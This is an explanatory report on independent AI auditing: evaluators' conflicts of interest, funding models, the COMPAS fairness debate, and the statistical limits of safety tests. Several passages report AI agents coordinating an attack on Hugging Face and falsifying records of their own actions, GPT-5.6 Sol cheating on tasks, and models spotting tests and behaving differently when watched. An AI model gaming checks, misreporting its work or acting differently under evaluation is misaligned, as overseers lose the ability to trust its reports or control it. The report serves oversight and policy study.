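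In September, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argued for much more disclosure in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She says it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" because nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make precise claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. She argues that standards will come only from many researchers debating the same evidence, which they can't do if only a few people have seen it in confidence.

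The November report supports her case. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together. If a dozen other experts had seen that evidence, they might have noticed something both groups missed.

But many safety advocates would accept Anthropic's reason for secrecy. If the redacted pages explain how to speed up AI research, publishing them could hasten the outcome the report warns about. The same secrecy protects Anthropic's lead over its rivals, so outsiders cannot separate the two motives. METR could judge whether each cut was justified, as it did in 2025, but it found some of the November redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

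## Who pays auditors, and who checks them

METR takes no money from Anthropic, but it can work inside the company only as long as Anthropic lets it. This gives METR a conflict of interest, because it owes the public an honest report but has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Researchers have measured how much similar conflicts distort the work of people who audit accounts, rate bonds or inspect factories.

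### How the conflict works

Suppose the vendor of the application-scoring software needs a bias audit and asks three firms for quotes. One of them recently failed a competitor's product, so the vendor hires another. The vendor pays the fee, sets the deadline and decides which records the auditor gets. The auditor finds an impact ratio of 0.79 and has to decide how to describe it. If the report is blunt, the firm could lose next year's contract, and perhaps contracts with other vendors who hear about it.

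The auditor can please the vendor without lying. It could add another month of data, in which the ratio happens to rise to 0.81, or leave out a test that nobody asked for. Even if every auditor were honest, vendors would tend to choose the lenient ones, and strict firms would gradually lose business.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who backed the state's two new laws on AI evaluators, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they must be careful about the companies they assess, "because we want them to let us back in." She asked what they were leaving unsaid. Her account is second-hand and she names nobody, but evaluators who feel this way are unlikely to say so publicly.

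Evaluators want developers to let them back in because they can't work without access. The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* describes them as subordinates of the developers for this reason. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI at first gave them two days on site. It invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

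SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit, had even less time to test OpenAI's Astra model before its release. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to five business days and SecureBio got four, although under the standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and disclosed the shortfall. It could have refused, but then it would have learned nothing about the model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power."

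Developers also let evaluators use their models for free, which can be worth a lot of money. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that thieves used a stolen METR access key to spend about $600,000 of free credit in three weeks. METR has acknowledged that free computing power and access to unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with developers.

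None of this proves that METR has softened a finding. In November it published its view that Anthropic's models might have crossed the company's own warning threshold. But readers can't tell which questions an evaluator chose not to ask.

### Bond ratings before 2008

A credit-rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's still charged the investors who bought them. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds and found that Moody's were higher on average. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. This suggests that who paid influenced the ratings, though it can't show which agency had been more accurate.

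By the 2000s, banks were selling securities built from thousands of mortgages, and could take their business to the agency that offered the best rating. The official US inquiry into the financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The conflict of interest wasn't the only cause, because the agencies had also badly underestimated the risk of a nationwide fall in house prices.

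Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits could repeat this mistake. The risk would probably grow if the law made audits compulsory. Many investors could buy only highly rated bonds, so banks needed a good rating, careful or not. If a law required AI audits but let companies choose the auditor, they would have a similar reason to look for the most lenient one.

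The comparison with rating agencies fits the evaluators of 2026 less well, because losing a client would do less harm to a non-profit funded by donations than to a rating agency. However, investors eventually find out whether a bond defaults, while the public may never find out that a safety audit was too generous.

### Financial audits after Enron

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts from its investors. In 2000, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) argue in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it didn't want to upset a valuable client.

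Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Companies still pay for their own audits, but a committee of independent directors, rather than management, now chooses the auditor. The act bans auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Arnold and Toner want to copy for AI. The board registers the firms that audit listed companies, sets standards for their work, inspects samples of it, and can fine firms or bar them from auditing.

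Some of the evidence that inspections help comes from countries that refused to admit the board's inspectors. Lamoreaux (2016) studied auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. The auditors the board could inspect were more willing than the others to report problems, such as doubts about whether a company would survive. This evidence is only moderately strong, because countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways.

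Inspections also haven't made audits reliable. The board's inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinions in 46% of the audits reviewed in 2023. The inspectors concentrate on riskier audits, so the overall rate is probably lower. The accounting firm KPMG also hired staff from the board and learned from them which of its audits the inspectors planned to examine. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined the firm $50 million in 2019.

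The AI industry could quite easily adopt accounting's rules on auditors' other business with the companies they audit. In September, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic, but Accenture also has a deal to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. US rules would generally forbid an accounting firm from having such a relationship with a company it audits. According to NPR, the companies' press releases didn't address the potential conflict of interest.

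The inspections would be harder to copy. The accounting board can compare an auditor's files with detailed standards. A similar board for AI could check whether an evaluator ran the tests it reported, kept proper records and disclosed its ties. But it would struggle to decide whether the evaluator had judged the risk of sabotage correctly, because there is no settled method for judging that risk.

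### A trial with polluting factories

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories must hire an auditor to measure their emissions and report the results to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment with 473 factories.

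About half the factories, chosen at random, continued to select and pay their own auditors. For the others, the researchers made several changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

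Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). The engineers' measurements showed the true figure was 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors invented numbers that would pass.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories then reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, with the largest cuts among the worst polluters. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the false readings can't have been due only to incompetence or to a few dishonest firms.

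The researchers made most of these changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. For example, random assignment might have achieved little if nobody had repeated the measurements.

The design would suit hiring software quite well because many vendors need roughly the same audit, and a second auditor can recalculate the impact ratios from the same records. A regulator could assign the auditors, pay them from a fund, and repeat one audit in ten.

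Frontier AI would be harder to audit this way. A second team could rerun tests on a stored copy of a model and catch an evaluator who had misreported the scores. But nobody can measure the chance that a model will someday sabotage its developer, so a fund can't pay evaluators more for estimating it correctly. Random assignment also requires many auditors who can do the same job. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told NPR that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world, and many of them specialise.

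### How evaluators were funded in 2026

METR relies on donations. In August it said it had raised $71 million in six months, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. Its donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and Pew Charitable Trusts, along with organisations connected to effective altruism. It refuses money from the companies whose models it evaluates and from their employees.

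METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, and other staff also came from leading developers. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some developers' employees, and that some people who worked on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with staff at AI companies. It now has a conflict-of-interest policy, under which the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

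Some critics have also looked at where the donors' money comes from. In September the writer Kevin Bass alleged that METR ultimately depends on Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose foundation owns shares in Anthropic. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the claim without verifying it. Moskovitz replied that he doesn't personally benefit from the shares. The head of Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker that Bass named as an intermediary, said the shares hadn't gone to his organisation.

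Transluce is more open to money from the industry. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that donations from Anthropic employees made up 32% of Transluce's revenue in 2025, and donations from OpenAI employees another 6%. These percentages exclude donations from people who no longer worked for a developer when they gave, even if they had just left. Transluce has never charged for an evaluation, although its policy would allow it to. The policy bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems.

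OpenAI isn't paying Transluce for its current assessment, but it covers the computing costs and must approve the staff who take part. Transluce says OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company has good reason to run security checks on people who will see its secrets, but it is odd for the company to decide whether its own assessors are independent enough.

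Some evaluators are businesses with investors. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, has received investment from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. If Anthropic still owns shares, it would profit from Goodfire's success and might also benefit from a report that embarrassed OpenAI. Nothing suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire's work, but readers of its findings would want to know about the investment.

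*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that these ties form a pattern in which wealthy people invest in AI companies and also finance charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. Bak-Coleman asks how the public would react if oil companies had similar ties to the organisations that checked them. He doesn't identify any finding that anyone changed, so his argument is mainly about whether the public has reason to trust the evaluators.

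Evaluators answer that they can hardly avoid such ties. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British firm that assesses safety-critical systems, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies. METR has had trouble hiring enough researchers despite its funding, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Excluding everyone who had worked for a developer would worsen the shortage and remove many of the people who know where a developer's problems are likely to be.

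### What 200 researchers asked for

On 18 September 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators published AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Transluce founded and chairs the forum, an association of twelve research organisations. The signatories wanted evaluators to control what they write and to disclose conflicts of interest. They said that developers shouldn't own or govern evaluators, have other significant business with them, or give them any reward that depends on their findings.

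The signatories also wanted several organisations with different expertise working inside each developer, free to publish their disagreements. They asked that evaluators be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and keep their funding after an unflattering report. They wanted evaluators to have access like that of senior staff, which OpenAI's November agreements didn't provide.

Two days earlier, the best-known ethics organisations had not signed the letter to the Senate requesting compulsory audits. This time Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology signed, as did Kokotajlo and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who both warn of catastrophe. They signed as individuals, which is easier than committing an organisation. The text was also easier to sign because it covered incidents of "real-world harm" and did not mention extinction.

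Many of the signatories work for evaluators and could gain business if developers accept the terms. That doesn't make the terms bad, and some would be inconvenient for evaluators. For example, Accenture wouldn't qualify if its work promoting Anthropic's tools counts as significant.

The letter recommends AEF-1, the forum's standard, as an example of the rules it wants. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found several gaps in it. For example, its question about whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor misses people who have just left a developer or are about to join one. He says METR could correctly answer "no" to this question even though one of the evaluators on its November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there. He cites METR's own disclosures for this.

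Other fields have closed this gap. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous four years. When American heart specialists write treatment guidelines, a panel member with ties to a relevant company may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. AI evaluators could similarly let a former OpenAI engineer explain how the company's monitoring works, while others write the conclusions.

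### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | What changes | Cost or drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | Developers pay into a fund, and the fund pays auditors | Someone has to run the fund, and developers can still refuse access |
| Assignment by a third party | A regulator or fund picks the auditor | New auditors need time to learn the system, and few are qualified |
| Government auditors | Public employees do the audit | Scarce experts on public salaries; possible political pressure |
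| Cooling-off periods | People wait before moving between a developer and its auditor | Fewer experts are available, and auditing becomes a less attractive job |
| Bans on equity | Auditors can't own shares in developers | Excludes former employees who can't yet sell; misses donors' shares |
| Licensing | Only approved auditors can do official audits | Fees and paperwork; may shut out journalists and community groups |
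| Standards board | A board sets rules for auditors and inspects their work | Needs permanent staff and a budget, and could fix bad tests in place |

**Pooled funding.** Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each leading developer pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. In 2025 that would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. Brundage and colleagues estimated that even their two most demanding kinds of audit would cost several million dollars a year, so these contributions should cover them. Siegel-Singh wants governments to contribute too. Anthropic has endorsed pooled funding.

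**Choosing the auditor.** Koivula and Tlaie want the fund to select the auditors as well as pay them, and to rotate them after a set period. A developer that can choose its auditor can favour a lenient one, even if the fund pays. They propose that an independent non-profit run the fund, but want the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, to help start it, which would give the Forum's members a chance to shape the rules. A developer could also still turn the chosen auditor away unless the law gives the auditor a right of entry.

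The Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes accountants wait a year before they take a senior financial post at a company they have audited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cooling-off periods among its protocols for assessors. Such rules cost the company little, but an evaluator's staff may want higher pay if they can't take the best-paid jobs in their field. Most staff would lose very little from a ban on owning shares in the companies they evaluate. But Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees of those companies often have to hold their shares for some time, so they couldn't evaluate their old company's models until they could sell.

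**Licences and standards.** A list of approved auditors protects buyers who can't tell a good auditor from a bad one. It also limits competition, and the approved firms may lobby to keep rivals out. The board that inspects accountants gets most of its money from fees on listed companies, and a board for AI auditors could charge AI developers. It could start by checking record-keeping and conflicts of interest, then add standards for judging risk once experts agree on them.

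A combination of these measures would probably work best. In Gujarat, auditors reported more honestly when someone other than the audited firm chose them, paid them and checked their readings. For frontier AI, that would require at least a pooled fund that picks the evaluators and a legal right of access for them. Without that right, Bauer-Kahan's evaluators would still have a reason to avoid upsetting the companies they evaluate.

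### Public or private auditors

A government could also do the audits itself. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied nine existing inspection systems, mostly American, to see when governments do this. According to the paper, auditors want to be chosen again, so they have a reason to be lenient when the company chooses them and to do good work when a public authority does.

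They recommend choosing auditors in three steps. The first is to judge how critical the audit is, which depends on how badly a failure could hurt outsiders, how uncertain the risk is, how sensitive the information is and how much it costs to check the company's claims. The more critical the audit, the more it needs a public or publicly appointed auditor. Next, the government should consider how many audits there will be and who has the staff, skill and access to do them. It can then match each kind of audit to a suitable auditor.

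American officials are closely involved in every stage of certifying airliners, where a mistake could kill hundreds of people. For radio equipment, private bodies collect and judge the evidence, and the government oversees those bodies. There are far too many devices for officials to examine each one, and the potential harm is relatively low.

For AI, this would mean that public bodies take a direct part in the most dangerous tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private firms could audit companies' governance and security and run most black-box tests, under public oversight. Few companies build frontier models, so officials might be able to handle the number of audits, but Stein and colleagues think a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union could need hundreds of staff.

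This seems a sensible division, but the evidence for it is limited. Stein and colleagues recorded who does the audits in each industry but didn't measure how well the audits work. They assume a system works when the auditor suits the risk. Public control can also be weaker than it looks. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the US regulator had delegated much of the aircraft's safety assessment to Boeing employees.

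Few government AI institutes have the powers of an inspectorate. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release when developers agree. For a time in 2026 it also needed the US government's consent, because the Trump administration had blocked American developers from giving it early access. The administration lifted the block on 11 October, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

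The institutes also help private evaluators. In July, an international network of institutes published guidance for outsiders new to running automated tests (NAAIMES, 2026). This is one of the roles Stein and colleagues had recommended for the institutes, and such help might gradually ease the shortage of qualified auditors.

Government checks can be as opaque to the public as private ones. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order led to a voluntary framework under which federal officials review frontier models, but the administration kept the framework confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish it because outsiders couldn't tell what officials were checking for.

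## How far audit tests can be trusted

An auditor with full access and no conflict of interest can still reach the wrong conclusion, because the tests have limits. The same software may pass or fail a bias audit depending on how the auditor defines fairness. A safety test may miss rare behaviour, or record only how a model acts when it detects signs of a test.

### One score, two verdicts

Courts in Broward County, Florida, used a score called COMPAS to help decide which defendants to release before trial. Its maker, Northpointe, rated each defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how journalists tested it in 2016. They got the scores through a public records request, counted any score above 4 as "higher risk", and looked up who was arrested again within two years.

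| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Higher-risk rating, among people with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Low-risk rating, among people with a new arrest (miss rate) | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among people with a higher-risk rating (precision) | 63% | 59% |

The journalists accused the software of bias because of the two middle rows. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk rating. Northpointe responded by citing the last row, where a higher-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups, so a judge could read it the same way regardless of the defendant's race. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a score might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view but biased from the defendant's.

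Both sides had calculated correctly. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the four figures constrain each other. If p is a group's base rate, PPV the score's precision and FNR its miss rate, the false positive rate is:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a score has a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people reoffend and the score flags 300 of them as higher-risk. Since 60% of its higher-risk ratings are right, it must also flag 200 of the 500 people who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of 0.40. In the second group, 300 people reoffend, so the score correctly flags 180 and wrongly flags 120. But 700 people in this group don't reoffend, so the false positive rate is only 0.17.

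So a score can have the same precision and the same miss rate in both groups and still wrongly flag people in one group more than twice as often. With those two measures equal, the difference would disappear only if the groups reoffended at the same rate or every higher-risk rating was right. Some critics thought ProPublica's cutoff of 4 for COMPAS scores was too low, but Chouldechova also found large differences in the error rates at a cutoff of 7.

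The most important measure depends on how the court uses the score. If a higher-risk rating keeps someone in jail, false positives do defendants the most harm. If it gets them a place on a support programme, people wrongly given a lower rating lose out.

The data can mislead too. ProPublica counted arrests, and if police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the difference in base rates partly reflects policing. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the journalists had also made a mistake in assembling their data, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake hardly changed the false positive and miss rates, so the main finding still held, but it affected the precision figures.

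*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no finite checklist can certify a model as fair, so an auditor cannot avoid choosing between fairness measures by applying every known one. As long as the data on two groups differ, a model that meets every criterion on the list will violate some other one. This limits audits less than it seems to, because the violated criterion may be one that nobody cares about.

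Auditors also don't need exact equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) show that many models can have similar false positive rates, miss rates and precision across groups, even if base rates differ moderately. Suppose two groups have base rates of 0.5 and 0.4. If a score has a precision of 0.75 in the first and 0.70 in the second, with miss rates of 0.30 and 0.25, the formula gives false positive rates of 0.23 and 0.21, so no measure differs by more than five percentage points. COMPAS would still fail a five-point limit, because its false positive rates were 21 points apart.

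The auditor should therefore choose several measures, and how much difference to tolerate, before seeing the results. A vendor that can choose afterwards will often find a measure that its software passes. Good results on several measures can still be misleading if the data are poor. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites work by Sariola and colleagues in which rebalanced hiring data seemed to reach parity on the usual measures. Data from audit studies, in which researchers typically send employers matched applications from different groups, still showed a disparity of about 10%.

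### What 300 clean runs can show

A bias auditor can often count thousands of real decisions, while a safety auditor may be looking for something a model does once in a thousand runs, or once in a million.

Suppose an auditor gives an agent 300 tasks and it never tries to break out of its test environment. If it tried on 1% of tasks on average, the chance of seeing no attempts in 300 tasks would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 1%.

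Even 300 clean runs may not be reassuring. If the true rate of breakout attempts were 0.1%, the auditor would still see 300 clean runs 74% of the time. At that rate, a developer that ran the agent 100,000 times could expect about 100 attempts. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the rate is three divided by the number of clean runs, so an auditor would need about 3,000 clean runs to lower the limit to 0.1%, and about three million to lower it to one in a million. That many runs may be practical for short questions, but not for tasks that take an agent hours.

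The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and that the tests resemble real use. Neither was true in the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and one of them set up the main message board the others used. About 1,200 agents eventually joined the board. Of the 533 that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part in the attack.

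An auditor who read 300 of those runs at random would have had at most a 1.5% chance of picking the run of the agent that started the board. Testing 300 agents in properly separate environments wouldn't have shown how the agents behaved once they could talk to each other.

Auditors can improve their chances of finding failures by testing where failures are likely. Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible in this way. An auditor who deliberately set impossible tasks might need far fewer runs to see an agent cheat, but the results would no longer show how often the agent cheats in ordinary work.

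### Eleven hours or 270

Frequent behaviour can also be hard to measure. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it completes in half of its attempts. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* points out that this isn't how long the model can keep running.

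GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR had to decide how to score such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
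| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not stated; far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Each way of scoring cheating can be defended. Someone who wants to know whether the model can do honest work should count cheating as failure. But this may underestimate the model's abilities, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it properly. Leaving out attempts that involved cheating avoids that problem, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Someone who worries about a model getting around its controls may see successful cheating as the ability to measure.

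METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, because other test scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. That conclusion was reasonable, but the other scores came from OpenAI, and METR's own test couldn't have supported it.

METR also thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so two careful auditors could get different results from the same model. The tools a model can use also affect its score. R&D World reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 on a benchmark when it worked alone and 91.9 when it could pass work to other agents. If the maximum score is 100, the same model missed over a quarter fewer points when it could delegate.

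The number of attempts can affect the result even more. If a model has a 10% chance of completing a dangerous task, an auditor who lets it try once will probably see it fail. Over ten independent attempts, the model has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, and a criminal can keep trying. A developer that wants a reassuring result can get one by giving the model poor tools and few attempts. Readers can detect this only if the report describes the tools, the number of attempts and the scoring rules.

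### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test could pass an audit and then misbehave in use. It might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The researchers, from LASR Labs and the UK's AI Security Institute, collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions. They showed these to each model and asked several questions about whether each record came from a test. The score is roughly how often a model would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect recognition 1.

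The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the three closed families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and by September METR was already testing Opus 5.5. If the trend continued, the models that auditors now examine are probably even better at spotting tests.

These scores measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, but it may not consider the question otherwise. The models may also have answered dishonestly, which Li and colleagues didn't test for. The results also depend on the material, since all the models rated conversations written by Claude as more lifelike than those written by GPT or Gemini. But other experiments cited in the paper suggest that awareness affects behaviour. When researchers weakened or strengthened a model's internal signals associated with recognising a test, its behaviour on safety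 tests changed.

An easier method is to read a model's written reasoning and count how often it mentions being tested. Li and colleagues treat this count as a minimum, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that when Apollo Research examined GPT-5.6 Sol, the model mentioned tests far less often than its predecessor had. It may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without mentioning it.

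A finding by Transluce makes the second explanation harder to dismiss. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Transluce gave models the same tasks but changed the apparent identity of the person asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when that person appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer models no longer reveal this, according to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce.

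A clean run is weaker evidence if the agent recognised it as a test. Suppose the agent with 300 clean runs had recognised 240 of them as tests, and would try to break out only when it believed its task was real. Only the other 60 runs would then be evidence about the danger. By the rule of thumb, the auditor could put the rate of breakout attempts below about 5% instead of 1%, and only if the auditor knew which 60 runs to count.

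Bad test results can mislead too, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may do things it would avoid if it thought real people could get hurt. That belief might excuse the model a little, but not the developer. Anthropic told its models they were in a simulation, and they then broke into real companies' systems.

METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious cheating, because this suggested the company would also notice worse misbehaviour. If a future model appeared to misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. An auditor therefore can't treat a fall in bad results as progress without knowing why they fell.

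This problem affects bias auditors less when they use records of real decisions. The employer's selection counts show how the hiring software treated actual applicants. If the auditor submits invented applications instead, a vendor's language model might recognise them as tests.

### Six days and 70,000 messages

The outside investigation of the attack on Hugging Face had the opposite problem, too much evidence. For most of their six days at OpenAI, the three researchers from METR and Redwood Research worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. They received a much fuller set on their last visit, and ended up with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board.

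Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. Tokens are the word fragments that language models process, and a million of them is roughly 750,000 English words, so three people couldn't have read even a small share of the transcripts in six days.

The researchers gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR reports that the agents made several mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's use of stolen credentials but didn't make it clear that this was malicious and deceptive. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, wrote that the agents' work was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

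GPT-5.6 Sol was also under investigation, since it ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR never caught it lying in its analysis but couldn't rule that out, and worried that reading about agents working together might encourage it to side with them. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. All the examples METR found were small, obvious trials, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to find.

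METR's figures for how many agents took part deserve more confidence than its account of why they did. To check whether important transcripts were missing, the researchers tried to trace 100 random messages from the board to the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. They did no similar check on what the agents were thinking, and relied on passages and summaries that the AI analysts had selected.

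METR says that without AI, the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time it had. More time and more freedom would both have helped. The researchers couldn't run the internal model that did most of the damage, and their remit didn't cover how its behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models and study their training data.

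### Too few auditors for too many models

Auditors rarely have the time or equipment for thousands of runs with different tools and scoring rules. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before its release instead of weeks. Several organisations may have to share one connection to the model with a usage limit, so they can't run large tests before the deadline.

Computing is expensive too. The Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI provided free. Brundage and colleagues expected a whole level 1 audit to cost about that much.

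Good test material can be expensive. An AI company asked the testing firm EquiStamp to build a harder version of a popular hacking test, using serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, the flaws for a test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million, before the cost of running it. Tests also become less useful over time. Once every model scores 95%, the test can't distinguish between them, and companies may have trained their models on it.

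More money wouldn't immediately produce more auditors. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work. That may be too strict, since one experienced engineer can often judge several kinds of work, but a six-person team auditing a frontier developer will still lack some of the expertise it needs.

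Audit work also goes out of date. METR published its two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. It had already tested a newer Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, and published a summary on 22 September. The reviews could still show whether Anthropic reasons well about risk, but they were less informative about its latest model.

Retesting everything after each change would be impractical. A developer with three models, four sets of tools and two filter settings has 24 combinations to test. Testing each one 3,000 times would take 72,000 runs, and after an update to one model, a third of the results might no longer hold.

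### Better tests and more honest reports

One reply is that auditors should work continuously instead of starting again before each release. An evaluator inside the company could repeat a short set of tests after every update and save the full set for major changes. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research's chief executive, wants outside testing to start during training. But if auditors repeat the same tests, developers may train their models to pass them, deliberately or not. Auditors would have to keep some tests secret and replace others regularly.

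Auditors could also study models in real use, where there are far more runs and fewer cues that a model is being tested. Chiodo recommends sampling a model's behaviour when it doesn't think anyone is looking. Steinhardt objects that random samples of real use don't let auditors anticipate new problems. Real use is better for measuring how often a known fault occurs, but if a fault could kill people, auditors have to look for it before anyone uses the model. Reading users' conversations also raises privacy questions, and METR's team at Anthropic can't see customer data.

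AI systems will probably have to do much of the transcript reading, so auditors need to know how often those systems make mistakes. Auditors could mix in transcripts with known misbehaviour and count how many the AI finds. They could also give the same transcripts to another developer's model, which would at least not be judging copies of itself. People would still have to check a random sample, including transcripts the AI had called harmless. None of this would have been easy in six days, but an embedded team could prepare it before the next incident.

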